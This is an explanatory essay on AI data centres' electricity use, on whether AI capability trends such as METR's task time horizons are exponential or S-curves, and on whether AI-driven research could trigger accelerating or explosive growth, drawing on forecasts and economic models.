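The last row is a rough guide, because the same centres train new models as well as performing tasks for users. The large providers reported only three times as many active users as a year earlier, so on these figures the work per user rose about fivefold.

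Heavier tasks probably explain much of that. A simple text answer takes a few tenths of a watt-hour, whereas Kauf shows an AI agent, a program that works through many steps on its own, using tens of watt-hours. If simple AI answers replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of what data centres use now. But the IEA finds that generating video, reasoning at length and running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple answer. Switching to a task that needs a hundred times as much energy cancels two years of tenfold yearly efficiency gains.

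Cheaper computing also encourages people to use more of it, an effect that energy economists call rebound. Suppose that the price of a task follows its energy use, and that whenever energy per task falls by some factor, the number of tasks rises by that factor to the power ε. Then

energy use ∝ (energy per task)^(1 − ε)

Greater efficiency lowers total energy use if ε is less than 1 and raises it if ε is more than 1. If ε is exactly 1, the extra use cancels the saving. A tenfold improvement in efficiency together with a 1.5-fold rise in energy use gives an ε of about 1.2. This surely overstates the rebound, because greater efficiency did not cause all the growth. People also took up agents because the models had become good enough to be useful, which would have raised demand even without the efficiency gain.

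### Grids, turbines and memory chips

The IEA's projection implies that growth in data centres' electricity use will slow. Going from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours in five years requires growth of 14 percent a year, down from 17, and a tripling for the AI centres requires 25 percent a year, down from 50. The supply of equipment, rather than money, is the constraint for now. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, largely in data centres, and the IEA expects 75 percent more in 2026, but its central projection for 2030 has hardly changed since 2025 because suppliers can't deliver fast enough.

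AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, which the IEA expects to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027. Transformers are scarce too, and grid connections are slow, so some American developers plan to build their own gas-fired power stations. But orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, so those may also be slow to arrive. An AI data centre's demand can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. To supply it reliably, a developer has to install 30 to 70 percent more generating equipment than the centre needs. By 2026 only about a fifth of these power projects had begun clearing land or building.

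These delays could hold back growth for a few years without ending it. The IEA thinks demand after 2030 could exceed its central projection if manufacturers catch up and energy-intensive uses of AI spread quickly. Demand could also fall short of the projection, because data centres now cost more than the companies can fund themselves, and lenders may lose confidence.

### A small part of the total

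How much a fast-growing part adds to the growth of the whole depends on its share. Data centres used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, so their growth of 17 percent the next year contributed

1.5% × 17% ≈ 0.25 percentage points

to the 3 percent growth in total electricity demand. Everything else contributed the other 2.75 points.

Data centres take a smaller share of all energy than of electricity, at about 0.3 percent in 2025. The share would be 0.7 percent if all their electricity had come from burning fuel that contained two and a half times as much energy as the electricity produced. In 2030 data centres should take around 3 percent of electricity and about half a percent of all energy, not counting losses in power stations.

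So far, AI has produced fast growth in a small part of energy use, but no exponential surge in the total. If data centres' electricity use kept growing by 14 percent a year and all other electricity use by 3 percent, data centres would take nearly 40 years to use as much as everything else combined. Investors also seem to regard AI's energy demand as small. The IEA studied share prices since the launch of ChatGPT and found that AI had not lifted energy companies in general, because its demand was "simply too small". However, makers of turbines and electrical equipment had become more closely tied to AI.

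AI's indirect effects on energy use could well be larger than the electricity it consumes. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI might raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 percent. It also estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules a year by then if companies overcame the obstacles to adopting them. By comparison, data centres would use about 3.4 exajoules in 2030. Both estimates of indirect effects depend on how widely people adopt AI.

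Dramatic change in computing could occur even if total energy use stayed flat. Sandberg considered how much energy an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described would need, and concluded that nobody knows. It might take an enormous computing project, or depend on a few clever ideas and need very little energy.

The strain is much greater where the data centres are. American data centres used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) expect them to use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8 percent, and to account for a third of all growth in American demand. Their estimate ranges from 521 to 843 terawatt-hours, depending on how many AI chips companies install, how long the chips last and how heavily they are used. Utilities have to decide now how many power stations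 to build, even though the gap between those figures is larger than the total American data centres used in 2024.

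## Can an exponential be told from an S-curve before it bends?

Anyone planning for fast growth in data centres, training compute or solar panels has to guess whether the growth rate will hold or fall. Past figures often don't help much, because an S-curve starts out as an exponential. By the time the two curves clearly differ, much of the growth may already be over.

### Why early figures leave the ceiling open

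Let E be the value a quantity would have reached by some date if it had kept growing exponentially. A logistic curve with the same early growth and a ceiling of K has by then reached

Q = E / (1 + E/K)

While E is small compared with K, the denominator is close to 1, so the ceiling hardly affects Q. Suppose two logistic curves have ceilings of 100 and 10,000. When the exponential reaches 5, the curves are at 4.76 and 5.00, about 5 percent apart. When it reaches 1,000, fewer than eight doublings later, they are at 91 and 909. An observer whose measurements were off by 5 percent could not have told the curves apart at the earlier point, and so could not have chosen between forecasts that differed tenfold.

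In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculated how far the exponential exceeds the S-curve at each stage of the S-curve's growth. He thought most readers would accept a 15 percent gap as significant, and the gap reaches that size when the S-curve is at 13 percent of its ceiling. The first two columns of the table agree with his figures, and the other two follow from the same equation.

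| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential is ahead by | Growth rate, as a share of the starting rate | Doubling times left before the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 95% | 4.2 |
| 13% | 15% | 87% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 25% | 80% | 2.0 |
| 33% | 50% | 67% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0 |

In practice the bend shows up later than this, because a forecaster has to fit the exponential to the data, and a slightly flatter exponential can also fit the start of a bend. Modis found that from 1859 until 1951, an exponential described cumulative American oil production about as well as an S-curve. By then the S-curve had reached around 20 percent of its ceiling.

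Faster growth gives less warning. An S-curve takes 2.7 of its original doubling times to rise from 13 percent of its ceiling to the midpoint. That is about 190 years for something that grows 1 percent a year, but one year for something that doubles every 131 days.

If growth still looks exponential, the ceiling is probably at least seven times the present level. This is only a lower bound, and the same data would fit a ceiling seven million times the present level. To get an upper bound, Modis assumed that no growth process can seriously affect society before it reaches a tenth of its final size. He concluded that when a technology starts to matter, it can grow only about tenfold more. Moore's law contradicts this assumption. Computers had plainly changed society by 2000, and Nvidia's Rubin has 8,000 times as many transistors as a Pentium 4 from that year.

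Modis's chapter also shows how much a fitted ceiling depends on the choice of data. His S-curve for world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off below 10 billion. When he used data going back to the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1,750 billion, plus or minus up to 75 percent.

### Ceilings that gave way

Several of the chapter's forecasts are now old enough to check. For Moore's law, Modis relied partly on Moore himself, who expected three more generations of chips (in 1995 he had expected five). Three doublings would put the ceiling at eight times the 2012 level. The two-year trend from Intel's first microprocessor gives about 3.4 billion transistors for 2012, so the ceiling would be around 27 billion. Ten years later, Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion on a single piece of silicon. However, Modis was tracking Intel's processors, which did fall far behind the two-year trend, so his forecast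 was right for them but not for chips in general.

Modis's forecast for internet use was less accurate. He thought that use in the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72 percent of the population, and that the European Union would not go much above 67 percent. He expected use in the rest of the world to rise from 18 percent to 33 percent in ten years and then pause for about a decade. More than nine in ten Americans and Europeans are now online. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, counted about 6 billion internet users in 2025. Even if that included everyone in the United States and the EU, about 70 percent of people elsewhere were online. Modis did expect another wave of growth in poorer countries eventually, but only after a pause that didn't happen.

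The oil curve looked right for much longer. Modis put the running total at 7 percent of its ceiling in the early 1930s and 20 percent in 1951. Those two points imply a midpoint around 1973, close to the actual 1970 peak in output. On a logistic curve, yearly output falls after the midpoint just as it rose before, so by 2025 it should have been down to roughly a seventh of its peak. Output did fall by almost half by 2008, but then horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing opened up oil in shale. By 2025 the United States was producing more than 13 million barrels a day, compared with 9.6 million in 1970, so nearly four decades of decline had not shown that the ceiling was real.

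One of his S-curves worked well. Using data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3 percent of all American deaths. Other forecasters expected far worse, but the figures up to 1995 followed his curve. However, AIDS already caused roughly 1 percent of deaths in 1988, so the curve was more than a third of the way to its ceiling and its bend could already be measured.

Projections of solar power have repeatedly put the bend too early. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016 and reached around 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The projection implied growth of 12 percent a year, but the actual rate was about 35 percent. For years, the agency's later outlooks repeated the error by projecting that yearly installations would stay close to their current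 level. A logistic curve has constant yearly additions only around its midpoint, so each outlook in effect placed the midpoint in the present. The IEA presents such scenarios as the result of governments' stated policies, not as predictions, but those policies kept changing in the same direction.

The IEA made the opposite error to American utilities, which in 1973 ordered power stations for growth that was about to stop. The IEA was also partly right about the direction, because growth in solar capacity slowed from about 44 percent a year between 2009 and 2016 to about 27 percent a year between 2016 and 2024. Growth rates fall along an S-curve, but nobody could tell from the slowdown how high the ceiling was.

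### How METR measures AI's time horizon

The same problem now arises with the best-known measure of AI progress. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it completes half the time. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program scores the results. For each AI, METR fits the equation

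ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and a and b are numbers fitted to that AI's results. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b). This equation describes a logistic curve for one AI across tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't determine whether horizons follow an S-curve over the years.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AIs usually finish them much faster. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

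In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it revised the tasks and re-estimated the trend. The table gives the results from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, with the yearly growth they imply.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Yearly multiple, revised tasks |
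|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 |

The doubling time here, 131 days, is almost the same as the 129 days used earlier with the threshold formula. On a logarithmic scale the line has steepened, whereas approaching a ceiling would flatten it. Some of the steepening comes from the choice of tasks. On the revised set, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent and GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, which makes the rise between them larger. The margin of error for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. A logistic curve at 20 percent of its ceiling has lost a fifth of its growth rate, and a slowdown of that size would fit within the margin.

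The data are weakest for the longest tasks. The revised set has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The best models now complete most of the set, so their scores depend on a few results on the longest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable on these tasks.

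Errors in the horizons matter less for the doubling time. If every human time were too low by the same factor, each horizon would be too low by that factor, and on a logarithmic scale the line would move down without changing slope. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times moved the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons 2.3-fold in either direction. At a doubling every 131 days, a 2.3-fold change is about five months of progress. An error that grew with task length could still distort the trend, for instance if METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people.

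### A ceiling of three hours

METR rejected a logistic trend because it saw no sign of growth slowing, and because small changes in early data would produce very different ceilings. Ge, Bastani and Bastani replied in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the data supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found that its midpoint fell on 6 June 2025.

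That date depends on how they measured errors. They minimised the squared difference between curve and data in units of time, whereas METR used logarithms. If a curve misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon of 173 minutes by 10 percent, the error is about 17 minutes, or about 300 when squared. A curve that gives GPT-4 twice its horizon of 5.4 minutes has a squared error of only 29. The handful of models from 2025 therefore determine nearly the whole fit. In logarithms, a twofold miss counts the same for every model, which suits the data better because METR's margins of error are roughly a factor of two for old and new models alike.

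Ge and colleagues give no figure for the ceiling, but we can estimate it from METR's original data. METR put o3, released in April 2025, at 94 minutes and Grok 4, released in July, at 109, so the curve must have been near 100 minutes at its midpoint in June. A logistic's ceiling is twice its midpoint value, so this one would level off at about 200 minutes. If the curve is also made to pass through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it fits the other models of 2025 quite well. It gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of a few seconds.

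Later models soon passed the implied ceiling. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) and assumes a 40-hour week.

| Model | METR's estimate | Time horizon | Multiple of the implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | at least 4.8 |
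| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | 12 |

The estimate for Opus 4.5 was above the ceiling before the paper appeared, though its margin of error included values below the ceiling. For Opus 4.6, even the low end of the range is above the ceiling. METR used revised tasks for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but the revision raised no model's estimate by more than 55 percent, which is too little to explain the gap.

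Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which an AI's horizon is the product of two S-curves. One represents the underlying language model and has its midpoint in November 2024. The other represents training in step-by-step reasoning, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and has its midpoint in June 2026. They proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can grow for a long time and level off only after the last one bends. In their idealised version, the growth rate falls in steps as each component levels off, whereas the rate METR measured went up. The version they fitted allows a temporary speed-up when reasoning training begins.

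That model stays close to METR's original trend until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Seven-month doublings from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would bring the time horizon to roughly six and a half hours by that date. The reasoning term could at most double after its midpoint, so the horizon should level off at around 13 hours, about a third of a working week, or a little higher if the underlying models still had room to improve.

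These results rule out two particular ceilings, but any S-curve with a ceiling well above 40 hours is still possible. Ge and colleagues said that they were not making a rigorous forecast, that continued exponential growth was plausible, and that data alone could not rule out either view. They wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, which their own curve also demonstrates.

Simple exponential forecasts for 2026 were also too low. According to Cotra, who works at METR, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. In January she guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. A working week is about that long, so her guess was too low by less than a factor of two, compared with a factor of 12 for the single S-curve.

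### Does every doubling mean the same?

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) questions the assumption in METR's equation that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. Difficulty rose steadily with task length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Their model predicted results on held-back tasks better than METR's equation did.

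This does not make the trend an illusion. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates nearly matched the horizons on METR's logarithmic chart. The flat stretch covers only part of the range, and every AI's score depends on tasks of all lengths.

Their result does show that the shape of the curve depends on the quantity plotted. Ability rises in roughly a straight line, so time horizons, which are close to the exponential of ability, rise exponentially. An AI's chance of completing a four-hour task starts near zero and can't go above 100 percent, so it has to follow some kind of S-curve. Chess computers' ratings and their odds of winning differed in the same way. Someone who predicts that AI progress will level off needs to specify which of these quantities will.

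The relationship between task length and difficulty could also change for longer tasks. METR's tasks reached only about 30 hours when Nguyen and Fithian studied them, and they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If difficulty rose more steeply, horizons would grow more slowly even if AI ability kept improving at the same pace. If it flattened again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a modest improvement in ability could raise horizons sharply.

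Other kinds of work may follow a different curve. METR's latest results, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

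Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He estimated that the benchmark horizon, the length of task an AI completes 80 percent of the time, was 26.7 hours in September 2026. The figure for OpenAI's real research work was about 12 minutes. He derived the first number from a different index of AI ability, so the ratio of 133 to 1 is uncertain, but only an enormous error would close the gap. The shorter horizon is not evidence of a ceiling, since exponential growth can start from any level. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend, which is more relevant to whether there is a ceiling, though this finding covers only June to October.

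### Evidence about the ceiling itself

Forecasts of a ceiling are most reliable when the forecaster knows what will run out, as California's energy commission did with households that lacked air conditioning. Modis could have used the same method for the internet, where the natural ceiling was everyone who might want to go online. Internet use in most countries was still far below that. A time horizon has no such maximum, because there is always a longer task.

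Splitting growth into its causes, as Moore did in 1975, also helps. For AI, developers' budgets limit the growth of training compute, whatever a curve fitted to time horizons implies. Ge and colleagues split growth this way into two S-curves, but they estimated both ceilings from the same 15 horizons. Independent evidence would have to come from measuring the components directly, such as by testing how much each further tenfold increase in reasoning training improves a model.

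Diminishing returns can increase the effort needed to sustain a trend long before they slow the trend itself, as they did when the chip industry needed more and more researchers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November 2026 report on AI research at Anthropic as finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns so far. This is better evidence against an imminent ceiling than a straight line on a chart, though it can't rule out a bottleneck that Anthropic hasn't reached yet.

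Looking at costs would have helped forecasters predict the growth of solar power. The price of panels fell by roughly a fifth each time the total number produced doubled, so each round of growth made solar power affordable to new buyers. A forecaster who expected installations to stop rising needed a reason to think that lower prices would not attract more customers.

A test can also produce an S-curve by running out of hard tasks. Once an AI completes nearly every task in the set, its measured horizon stops rising even if the AI keeps improving. METR added much longer tasks in November for this reason, and Faisal reports that the horizon on the new set is still doubling every 3.6 months. If it levels off later, METR can check whether the models are failing the longest tasks or have again completed nearly all of them.

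## Is AI raising the growth rate itself?

METR's time horizons have doubled faster since 2023 than they did before. But a few years of superexponential growth may only reflect heavier spending or a new way of training models, and those effects run out. For the growth rate to keep rising, something has to push it up again each time AI improves. The usual candidate is the loop Good described in 1965, in which machines do the research that produces better machines. AI researchers already use AI in their daily work. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see this as an early stage of Good's loop, while others see people using new tools.

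### The condition for acceleration

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that are good at research enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. Such a loop doesn't always raise the growth rate, as Moore's law showed.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) reduced the question to one number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort spent on it doubles. Quality means how much ability developers get from a given amount of computing. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles the software's quality, so effort grows faster than the problems get harder and progress accelerates. If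 r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, progress slows down, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls a "fizzle".

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a follow-up to that paper, gives a formula for successive doublings of software quality when the amount of computing stays fixed:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

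The number p measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and lower if they duplicate each other's work or have to share the same computers. The table assumes p = 1 and an initial doubling time of three months, Forethought's figure for recent software progress.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fifth | Time for infinitely many doublings |
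|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 months | 8.5 months | 24 months | 16 years | never |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | never |
| 1.2 | 3 months | 2.7 months | 2.4 months | 1.9 months | 27 months |
| 3.6 | 3 months | 1.8 months | 1.1 months | 12 days | 7.6 months |

When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, with exponent k = p × (1 − 1/r). A lower p makes the doubling times change more slowly but doesn't affect whether they shorten or lengthen.

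Forethought estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first. It based the estimate on data on how much software improved as research effort grew, then adjusted for shortages of computing power and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Those adjustments are partly guesswork. The low end of the range implies that progress would fizzle out quickly and the high end implies an explosion within eight months, so the question remains open.

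The model also limits how efficient software can become. Forethought guesses that the limit is between a million and 10^16 times the efficiency at the point when AI takes over the research. It assumes that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at the median estimate of 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of those doublings, when software is between 10 and about 460 times more efficient. Progress would accelerate until that point, then continue at a slowing pace.

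Even so, Forethought thinks it more likely than not that over three years' worth of AI progress would happen in one year, and gives a 20 percent chance of over ten years' worth. Much of this speedup comes from the initial jump, when AI replaces every human researcher and software progress becomes eight times as fast, on the median estimate. A large jump can compress several years of progress into one even if r is slightly below 1.

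### Evidence from one company

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the main measurement, an index combining many tests of ability, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

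The result depends on how one analyses the tests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

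Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other AI developers move faster.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, used METR's estimate to calculate how much faster AI alone was making progress at Anthropic. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then

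1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is right, the same calculation gives only 1.3. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that in August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they all now expect that in 2027 there will be an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

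METR's report was the largest single influence on these forecasts, so they share its uncertainty. But not all of them depend on the feedback loop. One of the group's methods assumes the recent pace will continue without further acceleration, and it still yields a forecast of the superhuman researcher by the end of 2027.

Anthropic defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. The company told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company already has.

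### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. She argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by far more. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve x times as fast, where

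½ + ½x = 2

so x is 3. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that research output is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing for experiments. Tripling output with the same computers then takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for some uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes, she arrives at four to nine times.

That would have been enough at the start of the acceleration. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the gain needed may now be about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. AI's help would have to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old rate, much as the chip industry needed ever more researchers to keep Moore's law going.

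Self-reports are weak evidence for such a large number. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a firmer figure. It reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

A 2026 study of other programmers shows how large the overstatement can be. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Releasing a program also involves deciding what to build, testing it and getting other people to approve it. By Amdahl's law, making coding 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30 percent if coding made up about 36 percent of the work and nothing else changed. With coding at that share of the work, even instant coding would raise releases by only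 56 percent.

This is a good reason to distrust counts of code, but a weaker objection to METR's finding, because METR measured how good the finished models were. That is closer to counting releases than lines of code. The study is more relevant to work outside the AI companies, where a tool that triples the amount of code may change the finished product little. METR's result covers tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

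### From AI research to the whole economy

In Kremer's model of population growth, more people produce more ideas, which in turn support a larger population. This feedback loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. Davidson argued in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy that AI could restore it. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarises his new loop as more ideas leading to more AI systems, which produce more ideas. This loop could continue as incomes rise, because a company that earns more money can buy more computers.

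Economists usually assume that output depends on technology A, machines and buildings K, and labour L:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

With α at about 0.35, doubling K alone raises output by only 27 percent, because the same number of workers has to operate twice as many machines. If machines could do all the work, they would count as labour too, and the formula would become Y = A × K. If people invest a fraction s of output and machines wear out at a rate d, the stock of machines then grows at a rate of s × A − d. That rate is constant if technology doesn't improve, but if the machines also do research, they raise A and therefore the growth rate.

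Davidson defined explosive growth as 30 percent a year, a rate that would double the world economy in about two years and eight months. He estimated a chance of more than 30 percent that human-level AI would arrive in time for explosive growth to happen by 2100, and at least a one-in-three chance that it would then happen. Together, these estimates imply at least a one-in-ten chance of explosive growth by 2100. He argued that economists should take the possibility seriously, though he did not consider it the most likely outcome.

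Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) adds the steps between investment and automation. Investors buy computing power, which together with better algorithms lets AI take over a larger share of tasks. The extra output then pays for more investment. GATE includes the cost of expanding quickly and can produce explosive growth. The timing depends heavily on how much computing AI would need to automate every task. Nobody knows that amount, so users have to assume one.

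### Are the growth assumptions justified?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion requires accelerating growth over a long period, and that defenders of the idea have not given enough evidence for such a strong assumption. Chalmers, for example, relied on the premise that a more intelligent system would be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Thorstad doubts this because good ideas become harder to find, as Bloom and others showed for chips, and because progress runs into bottlenecks and physical limits.

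Eth and Davidson can reply that r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Even in the chip industry, transistor density doubled about every two years while research effort doubled about every ten, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. People did the research, and their number grew much more slowly than density, so Moore's law did not lead to explosive growth. If chips had been able to do the research, effort would have grown as fast as chips did. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an r well above 1.

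This reply doesn't answer another of Thorstad's arguments, which is that exponential growth in computing has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess ratings. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip, or the efficiency of training, need not make a system twice as good at research. Thorstad therefore doubts Forethought's assumption that research labour grows in proportion to software quality. METR's finding is some evidence for the assumption, since Anthropic's better models seem to speed up research, but one year at one company can't show that it will hold through dozens of doublings.

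*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws a related distinction between making a model more efficient and making it more capable. A more efficient model lets a company run more copies on the same computers. More copies don't help with research tasks that no AI can yet do, and only a more capable model reduces the number of those tasks. An r measured from efficiency gains could therefore overstate the feedback while people still do part of the research.

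### Weak links

The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this idea to the whole economy. In their model every task is essential, so the slowest tasks limit total output. A number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is ½, their formula takes the same form as Amdahl's law:

output = 1 / (h/H + m/M)

Here h and m are the shares of tasks that people and machines do, and H and M are the amounts they produce per task, compared with the start. If machines do nine-tenths of the tasks and become infinitely productive, output rises tenfold and stops. If everyone whose work the machines took over moved to the remaining tasks, H would also rise tenfold, and output would stop at 100 times its starting level. With half the tasks automated, the limit is four times the starting level, even if all the displaced workers move.

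Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to American data and ran it forward. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, economic growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Even this conservative model can produce a mathematical singularity, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

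Jones and Tonetti's historical analysis supports the emphasis on automation. They calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their later productivity growth. But Jones and Tonetti identified which tasks had been automated, and when, by asking ChatGPT. They call this step a "heroic measurement" and describe their numbers as preliminary.

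Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers. Optimists mostly accept that these bottlenecks exist but expect AI to remove them sooner than economists do. In the fastest scenario in the Jones and Tonetti paper, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. A blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts at least 30 percent because automation will come earlier. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He thinks growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of such tasks.

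The two sides could settle part of their disagreement by observing which tasks people still do. An AI that replaced every researcher at a company would remove the weak links in AI research, meaning the tasks that slow down the rest, but farms and hospitals would still have theirs. AI research could therefore accelerate years before the economy did.

### Experiments, chips and power

Computing power is the most likely bottleneck inside an AI company. Researchers who think ten times as fast still have to wait for their experiments to finish. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace computing, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In the basic version of its model, the two were good substitutes, so an intelligence explosion could happen without extra computers. In a second version, which accounted for experiments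 on the best AI models needing more computing every year, labour could hardly replace computing, so adding researchers would achieve little without more chips.

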